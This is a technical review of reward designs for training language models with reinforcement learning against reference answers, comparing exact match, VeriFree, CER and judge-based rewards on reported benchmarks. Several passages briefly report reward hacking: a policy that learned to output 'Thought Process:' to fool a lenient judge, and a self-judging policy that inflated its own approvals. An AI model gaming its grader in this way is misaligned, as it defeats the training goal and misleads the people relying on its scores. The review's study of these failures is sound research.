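| | Sampled success, % | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
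| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy success, % | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| | Sampled success, % | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy success, % | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| | Sampled success, % | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answer, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one-half per token.

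Greedy success is similar for all four rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the probability-based rewards beat the binary one on this measure, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the log-probability reward did slightly worse than the binary one. With two runs per setting, most of these gaps are too small to matter.

The log-probability models lose between 9 and 14 percentage points when they sample their answers, while the binary models lose almost nothing. The yes-or-no example shows the same pattern, with the most likely answer right more often than a sampled one. The log-probability models also have by far the best perplexity, since they keep some probability on answers other than the most likely one. Binary and probability rewards do little to encourage this, because raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward.

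JEPO fell in between. In a separate comparison with groups of four, its sampled success was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than with plain log-probability rewards in all four settings, as one would expect from an objective closer to $\log p$. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference in greedy success and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile.

### Long answers and disappearing traces

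Long answers have very low probabilities, and the proofs are an extreme case. The original Llama model had a perplexity of 3.62 on them, so a proof of only 100 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, which the usual 32-bit number format would store as zero.

Normalisation could restore the size of the updates if the program used logarithms to keep small probabilities from rounding to zero. But the probabilities of long answers often differ by large factors, so one trace would usually have a much higher probability than the others in its group. In a group of 16 traces, its advantage would be about 3.9 and the others' about −0.26, as if it were the only success under exact match.

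Kwiatkowski and colleagues used groups of four here, without normalisation, and compared the rewards with supervised training on the reference answers alone:

| Model and dataset | Perplexity before training | Probability | Log-probability | Supervised | Trace length before training | Trace length, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
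| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The probability reward left perplexity unchanged on proofs and had mixed results on Alpaca. The log-probability reward matched supervised training in every case, but its traces nearly vanished. The models had essentially stopped reasoning before they answered, so the method had become supervised training. The mean token probability did almost as well on perplexity, and its traces also shrank. Trace lengths are measured in tokens and include about five tokens of formatting.

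Part of the cause seems to be that longer traces initially made the reference answer less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a negative correlation between trace length and the answer's log-probability among traces for the same question, so training favoured shorter ones. Reasoning was evidently useful on the short-answer datasets, where trace length also fell at first but then recovered, and the final perplexity was better than with supervised training.

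They tried several ways to keep the traces long. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for short traces both worked, but both made the reference answers less likely. They also prepared a model by training it to give the reference answers after its own traces. Its traces then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity was no better than with supervised training.

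Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually beat supervised training on long answers. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs lasted about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Long traces may therefore become useful only after much more training than the shorter runs provided.

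## When a correct answer has many wordings

In the proofs so far, a right answer is one that matches the reference answer character for character. Xiao and colleagues designed CER for questions where this requirement is too strict. Their example is "Is quantum physics deterministic?", whose reference answer is "No". During training, their model answered it 16 times in 10 different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." All 16 answers had essentially the same meaning, but only 2 were exactly "No". An exact-match reward gives 1 to those 2 and 0 to the other 14.

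A reward with the same expected value as exact match also has this error. Suppose one policy always answers with the full sentence, while another answers "No" half the time and "Yes" half the time. The first policy is always right, but it never writes the reference answer, so its expected reward is 0 under exact match, VeriFree and CER. The second is right only half the time, but its expected reward is 0.5.

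The error matters less if the policy can learn how the references are worded. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to avoid a checker's wrongful rejections, for example by adding the answer box that the checker required. Similarly, exact-match training can teach a model to write "No" instead of a sentence. But suppose the reference is "No" for 60% of such questions, "False" for 25% and a full sentence for 15%, and the question doesn't indicate which. Then even a policy that always answers correctly earns at most 0.6 on average.

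### How CER can match exact match and still credit a paraphrase

Xiao and colleagues say that CER has the same expected value as exact match, and also that it improves on exact match by rewarding other correct wordings. These claims are hard to combine:

1. Under every policy, the expected CER is the probability of writing "No".
2. If a policy moves some probability from "No" to a correct sentence, its expected CER falls by the amount it moves. It would fall just as much if the probability moved to "Yes".
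3. Training that follows the gradient of expected CER therefore has no more reason to favour the sentence than to favour "Yes".
4. So CER can credit the sentence as a right answer, on average, only if training follows some other direction.

Training follows a different direction because Xiao and colleagues detach the reward, which drops part of the gradient. Any average credit for paraphrases comes from this omission. The equivalence theorem does not justify that credit, and restoring the missing part of the gradient would remove it.

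Using VeriFree instead of exact match reduces noise but does not resolve the conflict either, because the average update is the same and still trains the model to write "No".

Even with the detached reward, training may not make a paraphrase more likely. Xiao and colleagues point out that CER gave all the correct sentences a positive reward. But training subtracts a baseline that averages $p$. Answers other than the reference have an average CER of at most $p$, so their advantages average zero or less.

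Suppose that every answer is right, and that half the traces are terse and half are wordy. The policy writes "No" 80% of the time after a terse trace and 5% of the time after a wordy one, and otherwise writes a full sentence. CER then gives "No" a reward of 0.756 and the sentence 0.180, so it trains the policy to write "No". By the earlier formula for two answers, this training is 58% as strong as with exact match.

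### When the departure helps and when it harms

Paraphrases can gain under CER when the policy also gives wrong answers that come from worse traces. The earlier example in which CER lowered the success probability shows this if we change what the answers mean. Replace 14 with "No", the common mistake 13 with "It is not deterministic", and 94 with "Yes". The first two still follow the same trace, and "Yes" follows another. The table shows how fast each answer's probability changes at the start of training, per unit of step size:

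| Reward | "No" (probability 0.1) | "It is not deterministic" (0.6) | "Yes" (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.0126 | −0.0144 | +0.0018 |
| CER | −0.0003 | +0.0113 | −0.0111 |
| Checker that accepts both correct wordings | −0.0018 | +0.0792 | −0.0774 |

Exact match at first makes the wrong answer, "Yes", more likely. Its update pushes the common sentence down more than "Yes", and some of the lost probability shifts to "Yes". CER makes "Yes" less likely. It scores both correct wordings 1/7 and "Yes" 0, so its update is exactly one-seventh of the update from a checker that accepts both wordings.

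With the original meanings, the same numbers show a failure, because the answer that gains most is 13, which is a mistake. CER depends only on the probability of each answer after each trace, and those probabilities are the same in both versions, so sampling more traces would not help distinguish a paraphrase from a mistake.

The hope behind CER is that a model that has reasoned its way to the right conclusion can phrase it in many ways but will seldom contradict it. Most answers that share traces with the reference would then be paraphrases of it. This is plausible for the question about quantum physics, but less so when the last step is itself hard, as with counting the multiples of 7.

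### What CER's partial credit measures

In the multiples-of-7 question, CER gave 0.752 to 14 and 0.313 to 13, which Xiao and colleagues explain by the closeness of the two numbers. The formula shows what the score really depends on. For any answer $b$, dividing its CER by the success probability gives

$$\frac{\rho(b,a^*)}{p}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(b\mid s,q)\,\pi(a^*\mid s,q)\big]}{\pi(b\mid q)\;\pi(a^*\mid q)}$$

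The ratio is 1 if the answers $b$ and $a^*$ are unrelated, and above 1 if the policy tends to reach both from the same traces. With $p$ as the baseline, an answer has a positive advantage exactly when this ratio is above 1.

The answers 13 and 14 could share traces. The multiples of 7 that end in 3 are $7k$ for $k$ = 9, 19, ..., 139. Computing (139 − 9)/10 gives 13, but the correct count is 14 because the list includes both ends. If a trace stops before adding the one, the policy could still write either number.

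The size of the numbers does not affect the score. If the model had written 139, the largest $k$, wherever it wrote 13, then 139 would have scored 0.313. An answer of 15 that came only from traces with a wrong method would score close to 0, although it is as close to 14 as 13 is. *RLPR* appeals to a similar intuition, that 199 is generally a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. But its reward depends only on the trace and the reference, so 199 and 1 would get the same reward if they followed the same trace.

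Paraphrase scores also depend on shared traces. In the quantum physics example, CER fell from common wordings such as "No" to long, specific sentences about the probabilistic nature of quantum states. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the smaller overlap between the long sentences and the other traces. But the weights in the estimate add up to 1, so a small overlap does not by itself lower the score. A sentence that only one trace could have produced gets that trace's VeriFree reward. This reward is low if the trace makes "No" unlikely, perhaps because it leads up to a long sentence, so CER can penalise an answer for its style as well as for errors.

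Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that CER estimates similarity imperfectly, and they tried averaging it with a rule-based checker's reward. In the multiples-of-7 question, the averaged reward would be 0.876 for 14 and 0.157 for 13, a much wider gap than with CER alone. In the example where CER lowered the success probability, an update using the averaged reward would instead raise it at a rate of about 0.006, if the checker accepts only 14.

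### Adding up the correct wordings

The theory itself offers a cleaner repair, which is to change what counts as a match. Let the answer class $C$ be the set of all wordings of the correct answer. The reward for a trace is then the total probability of these wordings:

$$P_C(s)=\sum_{a\in C}\pi(a\mid s,q)$$

Its average over traces is the chance that the policy writes some correct wording. This is also the expected reward from a checker that accepts every answer in $C$ and nothing else. The whole argument for VeriFree carries over, including the variance theorem, if training uses both parts of the gradient:

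$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_s[P_C(s)]=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[P_C(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)+\sum_{a\in C}\pi(a\mid s,q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,q)\Big]$$

The last term weights each wording by its current probability, so the policy isn't forced to adopt the reference's style. CER can also use $P_C(s)$ in place of $P(s)$. In the example with "No", "It is not deterministic" and "Yes", both correct wordings would then score 1 and "Yes" would score 0. But mistakes that share traces with a correct answer would still get credit.

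In practice, a designer can list only some of the correct wordings. The expected reward is then the probability of writing a listed wording, which is lower than the probability of a correct answer by the total probability of the unlisted correct wordings. If a reliable checker is available, the reward can be the total probability of the listed wordings, plus 1 if the sampled answer is correct but not on the list. This has the same expected value as using the checker alone to give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

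Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on MATH-12k, a set of math problems. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker, then sampled its answers to the same problems and kept those the checker accepted. This gave them several equivalent answers per question. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree on this extended dataset did slightly better on four math benchmarks than one trained on the original reference answers.

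The small gain is not surprising. Mathematical answers have few common forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6, and a model can soon learn which form the references use. The list also contained only wordings that the larger model produced after its own training. Questions answered in whole sentences would test the method better.

Another way to use a list of wordings is to include a separate copy of the question for each one, with that wording as the reference. Expected rewards add, so under VeriFree's reward the copies together give the same expected update as rewarding the sum of the wordings' probabilities. This would not work with a log-probability reward, which would push the policy to spread its probability over all the listed wordings.

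In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for varied answers without using a list of accepted wordings. They argue that reference-probability rewards make a model overfit the reference's wording. To measure this, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference answers, and people checked 2,000 of the rewrites and found them all valid. The researchers then tracked the probability the models gave the rewrites during training.

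Their remedy starts from *RLPR*'s average token probability. It adds a bonus if, after the same trace, the model's own answer has a lower average than the reference by at most a tenth of the reference's score. The bonus is 0.01 times the difference. If the reference scores 0.8, the main part of the reward is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the bonus is at most 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008.

The model trained this way gave the rewrites more probability than a model trained with *RLPR* did. But the bonus does not depend on meaning, so a wrong answer in the right range gets it too. The bonus is also so small that it can matter only when a group's main scores are nearly equal, because group normalisation then magnifies the remaining differences.

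### Models that grade by meaning

A separate language model can compare the meaning of an answer with the reference, so nobody has to list every acceptable wording. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, estimate that simple rules can check only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions in their exam data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to output 1 if an answer agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. The binary reward is this output, and the soft reward is the probability the judge assigns to outputting 1.

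If the program draws the verdict at random from the judge's probabilities, as the paper's formula states, the binary and soft rewards have the same expected value. Because the judge stays fixed while the policy learns, the two rewards also have the same expected gradient before normalisation. The soft reward only removes the noise of drawing a verdict, much as VeriFree removes the noise of drawing an answer. If the program instead always took the more likely verdict, the binary reward would round a probability of 0.6 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0, and the objectives would differ.

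The table shows the accuracy of the trained models in per cent, where REINFORCE++ is a later variant of REINFORCE:

| Algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Su and colleagues suggest that soft scores help with many subjects because they give less extreme rewards to ambiguous answers. On mathematics, the judge is probably so confident that its soft scores are nearly binary. The gain from soft scores disappears with REINFORCE++, however, so the evidence for them is mixed.

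A cruder soft score did much worse. It divided the number of words shared by the answer and the reference by the number of distinct words in the two combined. With RLOO, accuracy was 44.6% on mathematics and 16.6% on many subjects, compared with 58.5% and 26.3% for a rule that only checked whether the answer contained the reference. Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "Quantum physics is not deterministic", the opposite claim, "Quantum physics is deterministic", scores 0.8, while "No" scores 0 even when it correctly answers the question.

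Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded these tests and also produced the verdicts used to train the judge. The results may therefore partly reflect how well the policy learned to write answers that Qwen accepts, although Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies a similar arrangement, cautions that agreement with a stronger checker does not establish that an answer is correct.

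Some tasks have no reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each instruction into a checklist, and a judge model decides whether a response meets each item. The reward is the share of items met. For example, if the task is to write three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. With a fixed judge, this is a fixed partial-credit score, so it can rank policies in the wrong order. Dash and colleagues use the term "relaxation gap" for the amount by which this score exceeds strict success.

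They ask when a checklist nevertheless gives a better update than a single verdict on the whole response. With a single verdict, their 20-billion-parameter judge recognised 47.7% of fully correct responses and rejected 66.2% of failing ones. When judging individual checklist items, it recognised 87.3% of those that responses had met and rejected 71.7% of those they had failed.

Ideally, a failing response would receive a reward of 0. At these rates, the expected squared error relative to that ideal is 0.34 for a single verdict. With three items, assuming the judge's errors on them are independent, it is 0.29 for a response that meets one item and 0.50 for a response that meets two, so partial credit does the most harm on near misses. This measure somewhat overstates the harm because it also counts any shift that affects all responses equally, which a baseline would cancel.

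In their experiments, the checklist helped when the judge was weaker. The trained model followed 84.2% of instructions on the benchmark IFEval, compared with 80.8% when the same judge gave a single verdict. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0% for the checklist. The model scored 73.9% before training and 88.9% after training with exact rules.

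When the policy judged its own responses without safeguards, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The policy could raise its reward by approving more responses instead of improving them. Value equivalence protects VeriFree and CER from this, because more lenient judging alone cannot raise the policy's chance of writing the reference answer.

### Agreement with human labels

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report how well three kinds of reward agree with human judgement on general questions. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect scoring. They report about 0.90 for *RLPR*'s average token probability, 0.69 for a model-based checker and 0.61 for a rule-based one.

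These figures come from *RLPR*. The 0.61 and 0.69 appear in its text, but the 0.90 appears only in a chart. The text reports a lead of 20% or more over the model-based checker, which fits the 0.90 if it means percentage points. On mathematics, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the model-based one 0.92. The test used 50 general and 50 mathematical questions, each with eight responses that included both right and wrong ones.

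For a checker that only accepts or rejects, the measure has a simple form:

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=\tfrac12\big(1+\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}\big)$$

A score of 0.61 therefore means that the two shares differ by 22 percentage points. If the rule-based checker never accepted a wrong answer, it accepted 22% of the right ones. Other studies in the survey found that such checkers accept 35% to 58% of correct answers in general science and 86% to 93% in mathematics.

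The formula also shows that ties lower binary checkers' results on the test. Graded scores seldom tie, which is an advantage in training too. But the test measures only whether a reward ranks right answers above wrong ones on the same question, not whether it has the right expected value or treats all correct wordings alike.

The results also do not transfer directly to VeriFree and CER, the two methods with equivalence proofs. The comparison did not include CER, and the likelihood of the reference answer, which is closer to VeriFree's reward, did worse than the average token probability. The models that computed the probabilities also had not written the responses, whereas in training a policy scores its own traces, and its errors may change as it learns.

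### Choosing a reward for a set of questions

When a short answer has only one sensible form, such as a whole number or the letter of an option, exact match and correctness are nearly the same, so VeriFree's guarantees apply to the right objective. Zhou and colleagues kept only general questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, which makes such answers more likely. With no paraphrases to credit, any credit that CER gives to other answers goes to mistakes. That credit may still help distinguish between failed attempts, but nothing guarantees that the better ones get more of it.

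If an answer has a few predictable wordings, such as "8/5" and "1.6" or "No" and "False", the designer can list them and add up their probabilities. The equivalence proof then applies to nearly the right objective. The list needs updating during training, because the policy may start to use correct wordings that nobody expected. The designer can find these by reading a sample of the answers that are not on the list.

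When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, exact match is the wrong objective, so having the same expected objective is not a reason to use a graded reward. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as avoiding a judge model's error of accepting wrong answers, but taking on exact match's error of rejecting correct ones. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning, while accepting wrong ones can ruin a run if the policy learns to trigger the error. In one case from the survey, a judge accepted answers that only began like a line of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

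A designer who uses a judge should therefore measure both kinds of error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. CER needs a similar check, for which people could label a sample of answers that differ from the reference but have a positive advantage. The detached update is helping if most of these answers are paraphrases, but it is reinforcing mistakes if most are wrong. For answers longer than a sentence or so, the probability of any particular wording is usually too small for VeriFree or CER to give a useful reward.

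## What training runs show

In the fullest published comparison of exact match, VeriFree and CER, CER performed best. Its update leaves out part of the gradient, so it could train a different model from the other two. Exact match and VeriFree have the same expected update and should train similar models on average, but their results also differed substantially, and which did better depended on the training data.

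### Exact match, VeriFree and CER side by side

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, pretrained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and no further training. They used two training sets. The first, MATH-7.5K, has 7,500 mathematics problems, and each run went through them five times. The second has 50,000 university-level questions from WebInstruct, a collection that covers physics, chemistry, biology, finance and other subjects. They removed its mathematics questions, and each run went through the rest once. They trained with RLOO, using 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question.

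They tested the models on six benchmarks. Four consist of mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC23, AIME2024 and AIME2025), and a rule-based checker graded the answers. The other two, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, are multiple-choice tests on many subjects. The table gives the average accuracy over all six, in per cent:

| Reward | 4B, general training | 8B, general training | 4B, mathematical training | 8B, mathematical training |
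|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Model-based checker | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Average of rule-based reward and CER | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

In every column, CER beat the better of exact match and VeriFree by 2.1 to 2.8 points. The combined reward always scored highest, but by at most half a point.

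VeriFree finished 1.6 and 1.1 points behind exact match after general training, but 5.0 and 3.8 points ahead after mathematical training. The two rewards have the same expected gradient, so these gaps must come from noise in the updates, differences in implementation, or chance. Less noise could explain why VeriFree did better on mathematics. If the models rarely matched the exact wording of the reference answers at first, many groups in exact-match training contained no matching answer, and the models would have learned the reference format sooner with VeriFree. But less noise cannot easily explain why VeriFree did worse after general training, where exact matches are probably even rarer.

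The individual benchmarks make a single cause look even less likely. With the 4B model, about two-thirds of VeriFree's lead after mathematical training came from the multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, the exact-match model rose only from 42.0% before training to 46.7%, while VeriFree reached 59.9%. With the 8B model, the two rewards produced nearly the same multiple-choice scores, and the whole lead came from mathematics. Format may partly explain the 4B result, because the multiple-choice tests count an answer only if it matches the right option exactly, and a model trained on mathematics problems gets little practice at that.

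### How much a single run can tell

Xiao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or error bars. They averaged 16 rounds of answers on each mathematics benchmark, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

Half of the six-benchmark average also comes from AMC23 and the two AIME tests, which have only 100 problems between them. A model that reliably solves one more AIME problem gains 3.3 points on that test and 0.56 points on the overall average, which is more than CER's 0.5-point lead over the model-based checker with the 8B model. CER's lead over exact match is harder to dismiss because it is at least 2.2 points in all four columns.

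### VeriFree does better in its own paper

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions, also from WebInstruct. They used 8 attempts per question and 16 questions per step, for about 4,000 steps with the two smaller models and 3,000 with the largest. They compared VeriFree with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges whether an answer agrees with the reference. Xiao and colleagues later used the same judge as their model-based checker, so the two papers offer a rough check on each other:

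| Benchmark and model size | VeriFree, in the VeriFree paper | Model-based checker, in the VeriFree paper | VeriFree, in the CER paper | Model-based checker, in the CER paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7B | 46.9 | 47.0 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro, 4B | 63.5 | 63.0 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 67.2 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| SuperGPQA, 1.7B | 24.8 | 24.5 | – | – |
| SuperGPQA, 4B | 35.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 34.2 |
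| SuperGPQA, 8B | 38.0 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 37.7 |

The results for the model-based checker differ by at most 1.4 points between the papers. VeriFree's results are 1.8 to 6.0 points lower in the CER paper, which turns a small lead over the checker into a clear deficit. The papers differ in their training questions, numbers of attempts and test settings, but most of these differences should affect both methods, so something seems to have affected VeriFree in particular.

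One possible explanation is the length of the reference answers. Zhou and colleagues kept theirs under seven tokens, while Xiao and colleagues mention no limit. A model trained with VeriFree learns almost nothing from a question with a long reference answer, but a judge can still recognise a correct answer to it.

Small details of the code can matter as much as the choice of reward. As the variance results showed, removing the baseline lowered VeriFree's score by more than three points. When Zhou and colleagues cut the text at the visible answer tag instead of at a token boundary, training became unstable and the model did worse. Xiao and colleagues don't say how their version handled the cut or whether it kept the reference answer term. Without that term, VeriFree trains only the choice of trace.

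VeriFree's own comparison has a different weakness. The baseline's reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers whose length differed from the reference's. A correct answer much longer than the reference earned 0.5 instead of 1, so the baseline also trained the model to imitate the reference's style. These penalties could explain VeriFree's leads of up to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.9 on SuperGPQA, and the 8B model's faster learning with VeriFree, as easily as less noisy updates could.

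The training curves support VeriFree's objective, at least for short answers. As the 8B model trained, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.82 with the average probability it gave to the reference answer. Both numbers tend to rise during any successful run, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, but it would have been a bad sign for VeriFree if they had diverged.

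### What more traces buy

CER's score for an answer is an average over $M$ sampled traces. Xiao and colleagues varied $M$ on the 4B model with general training and reported how long each run took on four H100 graphics processors:

| Reward | Average accuracy, % | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Model-based checker | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 58.7 |
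| CER, $M$ = 1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| CER, $M$ = 2 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| CER, $M$ = 4 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| CER, $M$ = 8 | 48.2 | 59.3 |
| CER, $M$ = 16 | 48.7 | 67.4 |

This is the best-controlled evidence in the paper, because the five CER runs presumably differ only in $M$. If $M$ had no effect, five independent scores would be in increasing order only once in 120 times. Adding the second trace produced more than half of the gain and took 5.2 of the 20.4 extra hours. Two or four traces would be a sensible choice when training time is limited.

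The reason for the gain is less clear. Using more traces makes the scores less noisy, but it also changes the average update. With a single trace, the average update trains only the choice of trace. These runs cannot separate the effect of less noise from the effect of the changed update.

CER with one trace did as well as exact match, even though exact match also trains the answer. Perhaps the trace usually determines the answer in these models, so a model that learns to write better traces has little left to learn.

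The same run raises more doubts about the VeriFree baseline. CER with $M$ = 1 uses VeriFree's reward, $P(s)$, but omits the reference answer term, and it scored 1.5 points higher than VeriFree. Either that term lowered VeriFree's score, which would be surprising, or the gap came from chance or differences in the code. The VeriFree run also took 11.7 hours longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute VeriFree's heavy computation to extra queries to the model, but its reward needs only one extra pass per trace, and CER with $M$ = 1 needs that pass too.

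Longer outputs are a more likely reason. In the VeriFree paper, the 4B model trained with VeriFree wrote an average of 1,241 tokens per MMLU-Pro question, compared with 921 for the model trained with the checker. Output length might also explain why the rule-based run took 9.5 hours longer than the exact-match run, since comparing two short answers by rule should take little time. The runtimes therefore reflect the length of each model's outputs as well as the time needed to compute its reward.

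### Does credit for other wordings explain CER's lead?

The rule-based checker gives a binary reward, like exact match, but it also accepts equivalent forms of the answer, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Comparing models trained with each reward therefore shows roughly how much a model gains when training accepts equivalent forms.

After mathematical training, the rule-based reward beat exact match by 7.2 points with the 4B model and 6.4 with the 8B model, while CER beat it by 7.1 and 6.1. Accepting other forms of a right answer is enough to explain CER's whole lead on this dataset. Any further benefit from CER's partial credit for wrong answers was too small to see.

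However, VeriFree recovered 5.0 and 3.8 points of the loss without giving credit for other wordings. So exact match probably did badly on mathematics partly because the models were slow to learn the reference format. Either accepting more wordings or using a denser reward can reduce this problem.

After general training, CER scored 2.2 and 2.8 points higher than exact match. The rule-based reward scored 1.1 and 2.2 points higher than exact match, and the model-based checker 1.2 and 2.3. CER's remaining lead over these two, about half a point to a point, may come from paraphrases that the checkers rejected, partial credit, or chance.

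The benchmarks could not have shown CER's main intended benefit, credit for paraphrases, because a simple program can grade the answers to all six. Crediting paraphrases could improve scores on these benchmarks only indirectly, by making more of the training questions useful. In a better test, people would grade full-sentence answers to questions such as whether quantum physics is deterministic.

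### Later comparisons

*RLPR*, which appeared soon after VeriFree, includes a separate run of the method, this time with VeriFree's official code. The base model was the older Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 40.9% on seven benchmarks before training and 49.4% after. A model trained with a rule-based reward averaged 52.6%. Here too, VeriFree did worse against the alternatives than it had in its own paper.

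Rule-based training led VeriFree by the most on the mathematics and science tests Minerva (5.9 points), AIME24 (5.2) and TheoremQA (4.6), while VeriFree was half a point ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rule-based training accepts more than one wording of an answer, so the two rewards were not value-equivalent. The training settings probably differed as well. *RLPR*'s runs used 768 questions per batch, while VeriFree's published setting was 16. VeriFree's result also depended on the prompt used for testing, and *RLPR* reports the better result from two prompts.

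A 2026 table by Huang and colleagues also shows VeriFree behind a rule-based reward, with an average of 45.5% compared with 48.8%. Every VeriFree score in the table is identical to the one in *RLPR*, so this is not a second confirmation. The VeriFree averages in the two tables differ only because the newer one leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.

Piao and Park (2026) compared a binary reward with a likelihood reward under matched conditions in *GeneralThinker*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 21,204 mathematical and general questions using GRPO with 8 attempts per question. Models trained with either reward averaged 31.5% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. On four general multiple-choice benchmarks, the model trained with the likelihood reward scored higher, at 36.4% compared with 34.6%.

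This is limited evidence for denser rewards over credit for paraphrases as the explanation. The likelihood reward depends only on the reference answer, but it also differs from the binary reward in expected value and expected gradient, because it was $\log P(s)$, which the program detached and then normalised within each group. The experiment can therefore show that a graded score is useful, but not that one with the same expected value as the binary reward is useful.

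Even the gain of 1.8 points is uncertain. Piao and Park's full method starts from the likelihood reward and gives some tokens in the trace slightly more credit than others. One run limited this adjustment to at most 5% of each token's advantage. This made the method almost the same as the plain likelihood reward, yet it averaged 34.5% on the general benchmarks, 1.9 points below the plain reward. If such a small change can erase the whole gain, the gain may well be due to chance.

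Gains on these benchmarks can also have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. The result may not carry over to the CER runs, which used the newer Qwen3 models, but MATH-500 is one of the six benchmarks in those runs. Both the CER and VeriFree papers trained only Qwen models. Reliance on Qwen is typical of the field, with 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey using it.

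Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of exact match and VeriFree, using the same RLOO code for both. They found only small differences with 32 attempts per question. They also tried groups of four attempts, where VeriFree's lower noise should help more. VeriFree's sampled success was lower in three of four settings, by up to 2.3 points, and 2.5 points higher in the fourth. Repeated runs varied by similar amounts.

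This suggests that the two rewards produce roughly the same results when the code is the same, and that implementation or chance caused much of the gap between them in the CER paper. The theory predicts similar results for rewards with the same expected gradient. VeriFree's lower variance should have sped up training but did not, perhaps because the trace usually determines a mathematical answer and leaves little noise for VeriFree to remove.

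None of these other studies trained a model with CER, so the only evidence for its lead is one set of single runs. The best-supported explanation for that lead, at least on mathematics, is that CER gives credit for other wordings of the answer. Only the three-way test of exact match, published CER and CER with its full gradient could show whether the missing part of the gradient is responsible. At the published runtimes for the 4B model, three runs of each would take a little over three weeks on four H100s.
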